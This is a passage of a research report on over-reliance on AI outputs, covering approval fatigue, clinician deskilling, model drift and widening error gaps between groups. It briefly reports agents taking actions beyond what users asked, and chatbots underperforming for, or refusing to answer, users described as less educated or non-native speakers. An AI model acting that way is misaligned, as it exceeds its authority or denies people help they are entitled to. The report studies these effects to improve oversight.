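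One person can have both kinds of reason. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but found that the requests all looked alike, and said "after that, I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said "I'm not going to read anything". Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same thing approved automatically in future.

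### Loss of skill

People who stop checking may also become worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from before and after its introduction.

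Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In roughly the three months afterward, they did so in 22.4% of 648 examinations performed without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the average number found per examination hardly changed.

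Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. The number rose because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, who may have differed from earlier patients.

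The study's results with the AI switched on also support this doubt. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. After adjustment, that difference could be due to chance. But if the AI helps at all, a loss of unassisted skill does not easily explain why detection was no higher with it than before. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas.

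*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Its percentages are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Unassisted examinations with a finding | Before AI | Afterwards | AI still in use for other patients? |
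|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | Yes |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 27.2% | No |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 36.3% | No |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. This is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

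Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and any effect might fade once the AI is gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) makes this explanation less likely. It followed a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a long period anyway, which could hide a loss.

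The Polish result is therefore an early warning from one study, and *Augmentation or erosion?* rates it similarly. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a milder reading, "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it well and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital lets its staff lose the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong. None of these studies measured *w*. They show how well doctors spot problems without AI, which affects whether they can catch its misses, but a doctor who is good at this may still defer to the AI when it flags nothing.

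### What helps, and what it costs

One well-studied remedy is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which is a type of cognitive forcing. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. In five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. But three versions of cognitive forcing had no effect on bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and they did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

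The drawback is that the user does the work twice. This may be acceptable for a doctor naming a likely diagnosis, but a developer who wrote each function before seeing the agent's version would have little use for the agent. A lighter approach asks people to question the AI's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared versions of this approach with 214 people completing writing tasks with AI. The version that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding mental effort. Participants thought a different version, built around "what if" questions, was more helpful, so a company choosing between the two by user ratings would have picked the less effective one.

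Showing fewer permission prompts saves users' attention but also removes chances to catch errors. The testers' figures roughly illustrate this tradeoff. If a product showed so few prompts that users stayed at the early-session catch rate of 17%, those prompts would have to cover 80% of all dangerous commands just to match the 13.6% that testers caught overall. Even if the prompts covered every dangerous command, users would still miss 83%. Reducing the number of prompts therefore cannot help much on its own, and the remaining prompts must also be easier to judge.

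Many approval prompts are hard to judge however carefully people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A prompt that listed the files at risk and whether the user could restore them would be more useful. Producing that list takes extra work, and for some scripts nobody can know the effects without running them.

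Letting users write their own rules in advance has done worse than expected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Salerno and colleagues report that the users' own rules blocked fewer of these actions than approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. People had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. There has been less testing of when during a task to ask for confirmation. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, also cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred to confirm steps during a task rather than only at the end, when one early mistake can force a restart. This preference doesn't show that people catch more errors that way, and confirming intermediate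 steps means more interruptions.

A trial by Qazi and colleagues provides some evidence for displaying uncertainty. Doctors scored higher when they saw the model's general accuracy and traffic-light ratings, though producing the ratings required running three additional language models on every case. Such a display also draws attention away from answers the system is confident about, so it does little to help people catch confident errors, such as those that Gemini filled in for people in the study by Shi and colleagues.

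Experience can also lead people to rely on a tool less when it gives too many warnings. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy, and cite studies that counted 26 or 27 false alarms per examination, most of them brief. Doctors early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Those in mid-career learned to ignore the false ones, and most of those late in their careers stopped using the system, although several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved. These patterns are tentative because they come from only 13 interviews.

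Practice might keep people alert. A team could plant known errors among the real output, tell users immediately whether they caught them, and use the same errors to estimate *w*. The evidence that planted errors would work as training is indirect. Immediate feedback seemed to help in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but the people who received it were also paid. Anthropic's testers faced only one planted command each, so their results cannot show whether practice would have helped. Someone also has to write convincing errors and keep them out of the finished product, which is easy for a fake prompt but harder for a fault in real code.

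Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and giving a second look to long runs of approvals by the same person, but they tested neither measure. Rotated reviewers would often know less about the code they review, and second looks would take up another reviewer's time.

For skills that fade through disuse, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Switching it off during work with real patients may lead to missed findings. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If the AI caused that difference, they would find such a polyp in about eight fewer of every 100 examinations they did without it for practice. Simulation avoids this risk to patients but takes staff time.

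## Why can errors rise, and gaps between groups widen, after release?

A tool can make more errors over time even if nobody alters it, because the people, prices or illnesses it deals with have changed since its developers trained it. These changes seldom affect every group equally. The usual remedy is to retrain or adjust the tool with newer data, which in tests has narrowed some gaps between groups, left others unchanged and widened a few. Companies also introduce faults when they change their products. All of these changes affect the error rate, *e*, so accepted errors can rise even if users check as carefully as they did at release.

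### What changes around a tool

A model that estimates from a patient's records whether they will need a hospital bed in the next three months can face three kinds of change after release. Its inputs can shift. If patients start to phone the clinic instead of visiting, a model that counts visits receives lower numbers for people who are no healthier. The outcome can also become more or less common. In a bad flu winter, for example, more patients need a bed. Finally, the relationship between inputs and outcome can change. If a new drug lets people with poor kidney results stay at home, the same results now indicate a lower risk.

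X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs. Prior probability shift is a change in P(Y), how common the outcome is. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), how the outcome depends on the inputs.

When the outcome a model predicts becomes less common, a larger share of its alarms can be false even if the model distinguishes between patients exactly as well as before. Suppose it flags 80% of the patients who will need a bed and, wrongly, 10% of those who won't. If 100 patients in 1,000 will need one, it raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 53% of the alarms are false. If only 50 will need one, it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 70% are false. A nurse who sees only the alarms will find more of them wrong, although the error rate over all 1,000 patients, including those the model wrongly passed over, falls slightly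 from 11.0% to 10.5%.

If this happens in one group and not in another, a gap opens between them. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out which measures move. They assume that the outcome becomes more or less common within a group while patients who have the outcome, and patients who don't, look the same in the data as before. Then *T*, the share of true cases that the model flags, and *F*, the share of other people that it flags, both stay fixed in every group. The share of alarms that are right does not, because it also depends on *p*, the share of people who have the outcome:

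share of alarms that are right = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

If a hospital had made *T* and *F* equal across groups, they would stay equal, but if it had made the alarms equally reliable across groups, their reliability would generally become unequal. The gap between groups can therefore widen by one measure and stay the same by another, even for the same model.

### A risk score for five million veterans

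The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score called Care Assessment Needs to rank more than 5 million primary-care patients by their chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a version that was trained on 2016 records and went into use in January 2019. They recalculated the scores for December of each year from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with hospital admissions and deaths over the next 90 days. The table treats the tenth of veterans with the highest predicted risk as flagged.

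| Per 1,000 veterans | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and went into hospital or died | 18.2 | 14.2 |
| Flagged, but did neither | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| Not flagged, but went into hospital or died | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| **All errors** | 101.1 | 101.1 |

Between the two years, the number of veterans falsely flagged rose by an estimated 18,288, and the share of flags that proved right fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. A team watching overall accuracy would have missed both changes, because *e* over all outputs was 10.1% in both years.

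Most of this happened because the score ranks people and flags a tenth of them however healthy they are, while the share who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. With the same number of flags and fewer cases to find, more flags had to be wrong. The score still flagged about 48% of the true cases, and flagged veterans were still almost five times as likely as the average veteran to go into hospital or die.

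Kolla and colleagues also found that 19 of the score's inputs had shifted, including office visits, telehealth use and laboratory results. They suggest that these shifts contributed, but the evidence for that is weaker, because retraining the model without the suspected inputs did not reduce the drift. They did not measure whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed.

Performance was steady before the pandemic, and nearly all of the change came with it. Some veterans may have stayed away from hospital in 2020 even though they were as ill as the score implied. If so, part of the rise in "errors" was a change in behaviour. The published rates are for veterans as a whole, so they don't show whether false alarms were more common in some groups.

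### Wider gaps from better tools

The gap in error rates between two groups can widen even when both rates fall. If an update cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% in group A and from 12% to 9% in group B, the gap doubles from 2 percentage points to 4, and group B's error rate rises from 1.2 times group A's to 1.8 times. If both groups accept 40% of wrong outputs, the gap in accepted errors also doubles, from 0.8 points to 1.6. A gap can also close because the better-served group starts to receive worse output, so a gap is hard to interpret without the two error rates behind it.

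*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of the subject, reports rising errors and widening gaps between groups, or similar patterns. The researchers used the records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals to build and test three models, which estimated a patient's risk of death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them on operations from each quarter of 2014 to 2023. The tests were retrospective, so no surgeon acted on the results.

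They kept one copy of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever monitoring showed that its calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, had worsened for patients as a whole. They updated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times. Each update was mild and adjusted all patients' predicted risks by the same rule, so two patients with the same score before an update had the same score after it, whatever their race or sex.

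The pneumonia model's accuracy fell over the decade for both Black and White patients, but it fell faster for Black patients, and the gap grew. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. At the start, the model had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients, so an audit at release would not have indicated which group would later lose more accuracy.

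The comparison between women and men is more complicated. The table summarises the main results. Accuracy is the share of patients the model classified correctly (1 − *e*).

| Gap | Model left unchanged | Model updated |
|---|---|---|
| Race, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened, though both groups gained |
| Race, accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Sex, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its first size |
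| Sex, accuracy, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Sex, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No measurable effect |
| Sex, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

The last two rows describe the same model and the same patients. Without an update, the gap in calibration narrowed because predictions for men got worse while those for women stayed about as good. Updating improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a wider gap than not updating. Someone who looked only at the gap would have advised against the update, even though it helped both sexes.

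A wider accuracy gap also doesn't mean that the model served women worse. In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, since fewer women developed pneumonia and the model raised fewer false alarms about them. But among patients who went on to develop pneumonia, it caught a smaller share of cases in women than in men, by 17.9 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 34.4. Which group the model serves worse depends on whether a missed case matters more than a false alarm, and in medicine a missed case often matters more.

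Updating the readmission model restored its overall accuracy, but across all patients it then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start.

Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual (P < 0.01). Women had only 9% of the operations, and there were too few patients from racial groups other than Black and White to compare. The study is good evidence that gaps can move in either direction after release, and that an update aimed at the whole population can widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged, but it doesn't show how often each result would occur elsewhere.

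### House prices that moved under fixed values

Cook County, Illinois, taxes homes in proportion to values that the county assessor sets every three years. The assessor has long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay more than their share. The county replaced its old regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and richer data, starting with Chicago in 2021, followed by the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) used this schedule to study the effects of one algorithm in three markets.

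Liu's main measure is a price slope, which shows how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes with sale price, on a logarithmic scale. A slope of zero would mean that cheap and expensive homes had the same ratio on average. At a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for twice as much as another has a ratio about 27% lower.

In the southern suburbs, the slope was −0.46 in 2017. By 2020 it had moved to −0.38, because market prices had changed and the county had not yet reassessed any homes there. At that slope, a home that costs twice as much as another has a ratio about 23% lower. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

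In a hypothetical example, one home is worth $100,000 and assessed at $120,000, a ratio of 1.20, while another is worth $400,000 and assessed at $360,000, a ratio of 0.90. If the cheaper home's price then rises by 50% and the more expensive one's by 20%, the ratios become 0.80 and 0.75. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.05, although nobody changed the model or the assessments. Both assessments are now too low, but because the tax depends on relative assessments, the owner of the cheaper home is treated more fairly than before.

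Drift can also go the other way. Liu cites a study of Detroit, where market values fell faster than assessments and property tax came to fall much more heavily on owners of cheap homes.

When the new algorithm arrived, its effect differed greatly between the three areas. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Area and year | Average valuation error, before and after | Change in price slope |
|---|---|---|
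| Chicago, 2021 | 40.0%, 28.0% | +0.22 (0.04) |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | 17.1%, 15.9% | +0.04 (0.03) |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | 26.7%, 26.7% | +0.01 (0.03) |

Chicago's slope had been about −0.43, so the reform removed roughly half of it. Among homes of equal price, assessments also became less closely tied to a neighbourhood's racial make-up, although that estimate is less precise. Assessments in the northern suburbs had little error before the reform.

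The southern suburbs started out as unequal as Chicago and gained nothing from the reform. For homes sold in 2023, the slope was −0.39 with the old values and −0.43 with the new ones. One reason is that rising prices had already corrected part of the problem before 2023. The other is that price growth then slowed sharply in the neighbourhoods where it had been strongest. In the cheapest fifth, the prices of homes that sold more than once rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but by only 4% in 2023. The new values followed the level that each neighbourhood had reached, so they were too high where prices had been climbing fastest. This is concept drift, because the relationship between a home's address and its price changed just as the county applied the model.

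In Chicago, prices in the fast-rising neighbourhoods kept climbing after the reassessment, and the same method left homes there undervalued. Many of these homes were cheap, so undervaluing them happened to make the tax fairer. Timing therefore explains part of the algorithm's success in Chicago and part of its failure in the south. Liu argues from this that audits should be timed to changes in the market rather than to fixed dates.

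There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. First, the slope would be negative even if every assessment were right on average, because a buyer who overpays makes a home look both expensive and under-assessed. Second, the county changed its data and procedures along with its model, including a 2021 adjustment designed to make assessments less unequal. Chicago's 2024 reassessment used the algorithm without that adjustment and still showed about 70% of the improvement, so an improvement of that size doesn't require the adjustment. But Liu could not determine how much of the 2021 gain came from it.

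### When poorly served users leave

In these cases, the world changed independently of the tool. A tool can also change the data on which its developers later retrain it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such effects, describes a bank that charges higher interest to customers with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Some school districts instead try to prevent the outcome they predict. They give extra help to pupils who they predict may not graduate, so a correct warning can later look like an error.

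The loop that matters most for gaps between groups runs through the users themselves:

1. Developers train a model to minimise the average error, so the largest group has the most influence on it.
2. A smaller group whose speech, language or habits differ receives more errors.
3. More of its members give up on the product.
4. The next round of training data contains less from that group.
5. The retrained model suits the remaining majority better and the smaller group worse, and the process repeats.

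Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, put this into equations. The number of users in a group in the next round is the number now, multiplied by the share who stay, plus newcomers:

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's error rate, *e*, rises. In the simplest version, this share is 1 − *e*, so a group with a 20% error rate loses a fifth of its users each round.

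Suppose a product has 8,000 users in group A and 2,000 in group B. Each round, 800 new users join group A and 200 join group B, and the company then retrains the model. Assume that a group's error rate is 25% minus a fifth of its share of the training data. With 80% of the data, group A has an error rate of 25% − 16% = 9%, while group B, with 20%, has an error rate of 25% − 4% = 21%.

| Times retrained | Users in A | Users in B | *e* in A | *e* in B | Gap, points | *e* overall |
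|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 9.0% | 21.0% | 12.0 | 11.4% |
| 1 | 8,080 | 1,780 | 8.6% | 21.4% | 12.8 | 10.9% |
| 3 | 8,307 | 1,452 | 8.0% | 22.0% | 14.0 | 10.1% |
| 5 | 8,593 | 1,235 | 7.5% | 22.5% | 15.0 | 9.4% |
| Eventually | 12,841 | 841 | 6.2% | 23.8% | 17.5 | 7.3% |

The overall error rate falls by more than a third while group B's rises. Part of the overall improvement comes from users leaving, because they are no longer counted. With the original mix of users, the final overall rate would be 9.7%. The run levels off because newcomers keep arriving and a very small group has little data left to lose.

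Group B would shrink to about 950 users even if the company never retrained, because a 21% error rate is enough to drive people away. Retraining shrinks the group by about another 110 users and causes the rise in errors.

Gaps can also open between groups that start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a model must choose a single number to serve two groups, one of which needs −1 and the other +1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from what they need, and the share who stay is exp(−loss). When the groups are the same size, the number with the lowest average loss is 0, which serves them equally. Suppose chance makes the split 55 to 45. The best number then moves 0.1 towards what the larger group needs, so 44% of that group stay, compared with 30% of the smaller one. If equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the next split is about 55.5 to 44.5, and the imbalance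 keeps growing. If users were less likely to leave because of errors, the newcomers would restore the balance instead.

People also leave different products for different reasons. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) suggests that users of a speaker-verification system leave when it misidentifies them, but loan applicants leave when the lender rejects them, even if the rejection was correct. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a related loop in which people from a group with low admission rates stop applying, and the group may disappear from the pool of candidates. Taxpayers and hospital patients can't leave as easily, so these loops are mainly a risk for chatbots, speech recognisers and other products that people choose to use.

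### How much field evidence is there?

There is much less field evidence for the whole loop than its logic might suggest. Hashimoto and colleagues built ten versions of an autocomplete tool from different mixtures of tweets in African-American and standard American English. Workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk retyped tweets in one of the two dialects with the tool's help, then said whether they would keep using it, which gave 1,000 responses. But the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and they reported only whether they would quit, not whether they had. The researchers simulated the departures and the retraining because a live experiment would have cost too much.

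*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) also uses simulation, with examples from lending, opioid risk scoring and policing. In the lending example, a bank at first approves loans to two groups at equal rates. Defaults and repeated applications then lower one group's credit scores faster, and its approval rate falls behind. Such simulations show what could happen under stated assumptions and help a team see which assumptions matter.

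Field studies are better at testing a single link in the loop. Liu cites one by Lambrecht and Tucker, in which certain search advertisements appeared more often after searches for Black names because the algorithm had less data on those names and learned more slowly. This supports the link from less data to worse service, but the disparity faded as data accumulated, whereas the loop should have widened it.

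Even that step doesn't always hold. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed a disadvantaged group from the training data entirely and tested the models on everyone. They made eight comparisons, on data including income, criminal records, employment, credit and medical images, and measured the gap between groups in the share of actual positive cases that a model identified. Removing the group clearly widened the gap in only two comparisons, from 8 to 21 percentage points for women in an income dataset and from 1 to 6 for women in chest X-rays. In another, the gap narrowed.

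When Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative, the gap for women in the X-ray data rose from 1 to 9 points, more than it did when the training data contained no women. Their results make a different feedback loop plausible, one that they did not test but that could matter more for over-reliance. If a product treats every output that users accept as a correct example for later training, accepted errors become wrong labels. A group with a high accepted-wrong rate, *r*, would then supply the worst training data about itself, even if no users left.

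### What retraining does to gaps

Leaving a model unchanged after the data has shifted also has consequences for groups. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared several retraining strategies using glucose readings from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, retrained the models after each batch and tested them on patients whose data had not been used for training.

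The table gives the average gap between two groups in the share of high-risk weeks that the model found, in percentage points.

| Groups compared by | No retraining | Retrained on newest batch only | Retrained on all past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 |

Retraining on all past data gave a smaller gap in every row than no retraining did, and it also ranked patients' weeks by risk more accurately. Bilionis and colleagues write that using only the newest batch consistently made gaps larger, but their averages are more mixed. That method gave larger gaps than using all past data in three rows, but it gave the smallest gap between the sexes. It was worse than no retraining only in the comparison by age, by one point. Each batch held only about 20 patients per dataset, so some of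 these differences are probably noise.

The result for education again depends on the measure. Retraining on all past data narrowed the gap in the share of high-risk weeks detected from 25 percentage points to 17. But the gap in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases by risk, rose from 0.07 to 0.10, even though average AUC improved from 0.59 to 0.64.

Retraining also changes predictions for individual patients, with up to 7% flipping from one version to the next. Unstable predictions were more common for older children (4.2%) than for younger ones (1.3%), and somewhat more common for girls and for children from poorer homes. A family or clinician who has learned where a model tends to fail may have to relearn this after each update.

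### Updating with groups in mind

The updates that Davis and colleagues tested responded to performance across all patients. Other methods are designed to protect groups directly. Hashimoto and colleagues replaced the usual goal of a low average loss with distributionally robust optimisation, which ignores examples whose loss is below a cut-off and gives the most weight to those with the largest losses. A small group that receives most of the serious errors therefore gains influence over the model, even if nobody has recorded its members' race or dialect.

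In a simulation with two groups, ordinary retraining became unstable, and on most runs accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the robust version, accuracy stayed at about 80%. In the autocomplete test, the robust version raised the share of workers typing African-American English who would keep using the tool from 70% to 85%, while the share among other workers fell slightly. However, the method can give weight to mislabelled and malicious examples instead, because they also produce large losses. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

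Asiaee and Aryan's method requires each person's group membership. It uses new, unlabelled data to estimate how common the outcome has become in each group and corrects the predicted risks to match. It then sets a separate threshold for each group so that the model flags the same share of each. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, it achieved this with little loss of performance. It assumes that only the outcome's frequency has changed, which would be hard to check without new labels.

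*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring* takes a similar approach to loans.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested models on data that included a simulated recession, when gaps between racial groups tended to be largest. Recalibrating the models separately for each group cut the gap in approval rates by about 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.5) and left AUC unchanged.

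Both methods equalise how often people in each group are flagged or approved, which is different from equalising errors. If an illness has become twice as common in one group, flagging equal shares of both groups means missing more patients in that group or raising more false alarms in the other. None of the tests of these three methods took place in a live product.

Whether collecting more data from a poorly served group is a safer remedy depends on the labels. When Ceccon and colleagues mislabelled a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive cases, the gap was smaller in six of eight comparisons when the group was left out of training than when it was included, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. A team that suspects biased labels should correct them before collecting more data.

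To check whether an update helped, a team can keep a frozen copy of the old model and run both versions on the same newly labelled cases. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) studied this comparison in simulations and concluded that a claim that an update narrowed a gap needs an explicit margin, a statistical method suited to how the team sampled its cases, and separate results for each group.

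## Do the groups that receive more errors also accept more of them?

When one group receives more errors than another and also accepts a larger share of them, the two disadvantages multiply. Suppose 4% of the outputs group A receives are wrong and its members accept half of those errors, while 6% of the outputs group B receives are wrong and its members accept three-quarters of them. The accepted-wrong rate, *r*, is then 2.0% in group A and 4.5% in group B, so a 1.5-fold gap in errors becomes a 2.25-fold gap in accepted errors.

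| | *e* | *w* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| Group B | 6% | 75% | 4.5% |
| Group B, if the tool served it as well as group A | 4% | 75% | 3.0% |
| Group B, if it caught errors as well as group A | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |

Either improvement would remove 1.5 percentage points of the 2.5-point gap between the groups. An audit of the model alone would find only the gap in *e*.

More checking can also offset a higher error rate. If group B caught two-thirds of its errors, its *r* would be 2.0% as well. Lijo's model predicts this for well-informed users, but only if both groups are equally good at finding errors. Someone whose dictation software gets every third word wrong soon learns to reread the transcript, but someone who asks a medical question in their second language may get a worse answer and also find it harder to see what is wrong with it.

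No published study appears to have measured *e* and *w* for the same groups in the same live product. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, and the best evidence that *w* differs between groups concerns people with little experience of the subject.

### Who receives more errors

Gaps in *e* are easiest to measure in speech recognition, because researchers can compare the transcript with what the speaker said. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews through commercial systems from five large companies. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Companies have since replaced those systems, so today's gap may be much smaller.

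Whether anyone accepts such errors depends on who reads the transcript. The speaker will notice many of them, but a colleague who reads the transcript a week later has nothing to compare it with and may take a garbled sentence for what the speaker said.

A chatbot's error rate depends on the language of the question. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) tested 36 language models on the same exam questions in 29 languages and found gaps in accuracy of up to about 24 percentage points between widely used languages and those with little training text. Because the questions were the same, differences in subject matter can't explain the gap. In a live product, speakers of different languages also ask about different things, so the gap could be larger or smaller.

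A model may also answer differently because of information it has about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions along with short invented biographies of the person asking. The models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education or limited English, and the drop was largest when both applied. One model, Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer about 11% of questions attributed to less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

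Refusals and wrong answers need separate counts because a refusal disadvantages the user but can't become an accepted error. The models in that test are also several generations old, and few people give a chatbot a biography of themselves. Real users give subtler clues, such as spelling and grammar, and models could respond to those more weakly or more strongly.

None of these three studies observed what people did with the errors. They could therefore find a gap in *e* but not in *r*.

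### Who catches fewer of them

Dratsch's mammogram experiment is the most direct evidence that inexperienced people accept more errors, because every radiologist used the same supposed AI. When its suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were about 1.5 times as likely as very experienced ones to give a wrong rating. If most of those wrong ratings copied the suggestion, the ratio of *w* between the two groups of radiologists was about the same as in the example of groups A and B. Some of the difference may be unrelated to the AI, since people new to a task make more mistakes unaided.

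Data from real products are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. The study compared sessions that were similar in kind, value, date and subject. "Verified success" means that the user achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests.

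| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned, among sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The study measured neither *e* nor *w*, so it does not show whether novices accept more of the agent's mistakes. A novice who gives up has probably noticed that something is wrong, so some of the abandoned sessions contain errors that the user caught but could not repair. The study may also count a session as a success when a novice thanks the agent for faulty code, because it treats the user's confirmation as evidence of success.

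Part of the link between expertise and catching errors is also built into the data, because Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A user who misses Claude's mistakes is therefore more likely to get a low rating.

Still, two of the study's results can help a team decide which groups to compare. First, success differed little by occupation. Among sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, a much smaller gap than the one between novices and others. Second, experts have more to check. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. An expert could be better at spotting any single error and still accept more errors per instruction.

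Experience with the tool and knowledge of the subject may have opposite effects on *w*. The code reviewers studied by Yu, Jia and colleagues approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience with it. An experienced programmer who has used an agent daily for a year has both, so a label such as "expert" alone predicts little about *w*.

The evidence about AI literacy is even weaker. The first Pakistani trial included only doctors with AI training, so it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have accepted more errors. Confidence is a separate trait. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people who overestimated their own ability relied on AI too little. None of these studies compared native and non-native speakers. A reader with limited English might miss a subtle mistake in a fluent answer, or might distrust their own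 reading and look the answer up.

### When the error is about someone else

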